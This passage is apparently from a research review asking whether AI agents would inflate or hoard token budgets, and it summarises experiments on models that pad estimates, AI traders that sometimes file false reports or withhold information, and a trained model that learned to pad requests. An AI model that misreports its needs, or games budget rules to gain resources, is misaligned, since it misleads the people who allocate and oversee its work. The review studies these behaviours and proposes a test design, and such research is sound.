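The remedy also requires the allocator to know exactly what selection is worth to an agent. In a calculation with ideal decision-makers, when that value was off by 5 percent, the simpler version of the remedy chose the right agents in the right order only about 15 percent of the time, and the more elaborate version 46.5 percent of the time. An allocator that tries to pay department heads for honest requests has the same problem, because it rarely knows how much they value slack.

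#### Padding that an allocator can subtract

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight models in a game where an advisor knows a number and wants the listener to believe it is somewhat higher. In theory, the advisor should be vague, because a listener who knows about the bias will not trust an exact figure. By default, the models instead stated the true number plus their bias, so a model would say 70 if the number was 60 and the bias was 10.

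Padding of this kind would be harmless in a budget request if the allocator knew the amount and could subtract it. Human reviewers attempt this when they cut every request, but people who expect a cut learn to ask for more. The experiment did not establish whether models would learn this too. When the researchers told the models how many vague categories the theory called for, the reasoning models could work out the correct categories and use them. Those models could evidently be strategic when prompted, though they had not been by default.

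#### Traders with budgets that follow results

The experiment closest to a ratchet is a simulated trading firm in Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026), *Language–Action Decoupling*. Two AI traders worked for ten rounds under an AI manager, and a founder set the level of competitive pressure. In one version, a fixed rule changed the traders' budgets according to what they had done. In the other, the manager divided the capital according to what the traders reported, so they could gain from a false report only in that version.

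The traders hardly ever lied about their positions. They made 23 false reports in 1,200 decisions under the fixed rule and 4 in 1,200 when reports could affect the money. The design did not guarantee that lying would be profitable, and too few traders lied to show whether it was.

Under the fixed rule, competition made traders slightly less helpful. They withheld useful market information from their colleague 1.7 percent of the time without pressure and 6.1 percent of the time when the founder applied any pressure. Greater pressure had no clear further effect. When the manager divided the capital, pressure had no clear effect on how often traders withheld information.

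The traders were honest, whereas the agents in Zhou and colleagues' experiment exaggerated their confidence. Zhou and colleagues explained how each report would be rewarded, but the traders had to work out for themselves whether lying might help. Confidence is also a judgment that an agent can subtly distort, while a trader's position is a fact. A request for tokens is probably closer to a judgment, because nobody knows exactly how many an agent will need.

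Budgets in the trading firm depended on past behavior, but the experiment tested whether traders lied or withheld information, not whether they used more of a resource to get more of it later. All the agents ran on a single model from 2024, Llama 3.3.

### Sharing a limited resource

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studies a game in which agents bid for shares of a resource. Each agent pays its bid and gets a share in proportion to it. Suppose there are two agents, and the whole resource is worth 2 to each. If both bid 0.5, each gets half, worth 1, and keeps 0.5 after paying. Neither can do better by changing its bid while the other's bid stays the same. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but keeps 0.9.

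Agents told to maximize their profit in the current round settled on the higher, selfish bids. Other agents moved toward low bids after reading that the game had ten rounds, that both sides would gain from lower bids, and that they should punish an opponent who took advantage. In a related game, agents that knew about the later rounds but got no such advice changed their behavior only slowly.

This suggests that current models can weigh later rounds when a prompt tells them to and explains the benefit. The prompt contained much of the strategic reasoning, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an agent would discover a ratchet on its own. In their reasoning, the models also gave less weight to cooperation as the last round approached, much as a ratchet effect should disappear in the last stage of a task.

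Agents can also overuse a shared resource without trying to get a larger share. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to request one unit of a limited supply. Groups of larger models exceeded the supply in 72.5 percent of rounds and groups of smaller models in 53.8 percent, though the comparison was not fully controlled. Agents choosing at random with well-chosen odds would have exceeded it in about 26 to 31 percent. Agents scored points for not requesting a unit when the supply was overloaded, so the overload was a failure to coordinate, as models that reason alike tend to make the same choice at the same time.

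The same tendency can leave resources idle. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had 16 agents send jobs to two simulated servers, one of which had just recovered from a failure. When nine jobs remained, the recovered server could process six and the other could process two. Once the agents learned that the larger server was working again, all nine agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it in every group, so they completed six jobs instead of a possible eight. For two other models, giving each agent in a group a different number, without instructions for using it, spread the requests better and increased the number of completed jobs.

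An allocator who sees a group of agents overload a system, or leave part of it unused, therefore cannot infer that the agents are trying to influence their future budgets.

### Promised rewards and effort

Two studies from 2026 found that promising models something they want had little or no effect on how they worked. This is some evidence against the idea that a larger budget works as a reward.

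In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. Promising money for each correct answer had no detectable effect on accuracy. On four of the tasks, the models averaged at least 90 percent without it, which left little room for improvement. On the harder ones, such as sudoku, accuracy may have been limited by ability rather than effort.

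Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, avoided this problem by using writing tasks, where a model can nearly always do better. They first inferred the preferences of seven models from their choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives or adopting different policies. They then told each model that a sponsor would bring about a particular outcome if its text won a competition. Judges who did not know about the promises compared the texts.

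| What differed between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the text from the first prompt |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model preferred, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A direct appeal to make a strong effort, or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Offering the models an outcome they preferred made no clear difference to their writing, although they could write better when the prompt asked directly for effort. Some consequences did affect their work, which got worse when success would fund something harmful.

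The results make it less likely that a model would waste tokens just to win a larger allowance as a prize. But a larger budget can also help a model do its next task, and neither study tested that case. An agent may care about finishing its users' work and want tokens for that purpose. It is also easier to use more tokens than to write a better essay, so a promised reward might affect token use even if it doesn't affect quality. In Zhou, Zhang and colleagues' experiment, stated payoffs strongly affected a number that the models could change at will.

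These studies also leave open what training would do. The model in *SelfBudgeter* learned to pad although nobody had promised it anything.

### What a direct test would need

These experiments suggest that a test of the ratchet effect should give two groups of agents sentences of the same length, one saying that the next budget depends on current use and the other that it is fixed. Researchers should not use a comparison group that reads nothing, because even the neutral sentence in Nabi and colleagues' experiment changed the share of solved tasks by 7.2 points.

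The early tasks should leave the agent with tokens to spare, and at least one later task should need more tokens than a frugal agent would have left. A budget that covers only two attempts at a program leaves no tokens to waste. The researchers should also check that the agent understands the rule, since an agent that misjudges its needs as badly as those in Bai and colleagues' study might not realize that it will run short.

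Prompting existing models would show only whether they respond to such a rule. To find out whether training creates the behavior, researchers would have to train one copy of a model under each rule, with a reward that covers the whole series of tasks. They would need many runs because token use varies so much even when the task stays the same.

Workplaces are harder to study because people there can override a cap, restart a stopped run or adjust an agent's budget over several months. Nabi and colleagues point out that benchmarks cannot capture this. A company could give some teams' agents budgets based on past use and other teams' agents fixed budgets. It would also have to record whether the employee or the agent decided to spend the extra tokens, because an employee who wants to keep a large allowance could produce the same pattern as an agent that had learned to protect its own.
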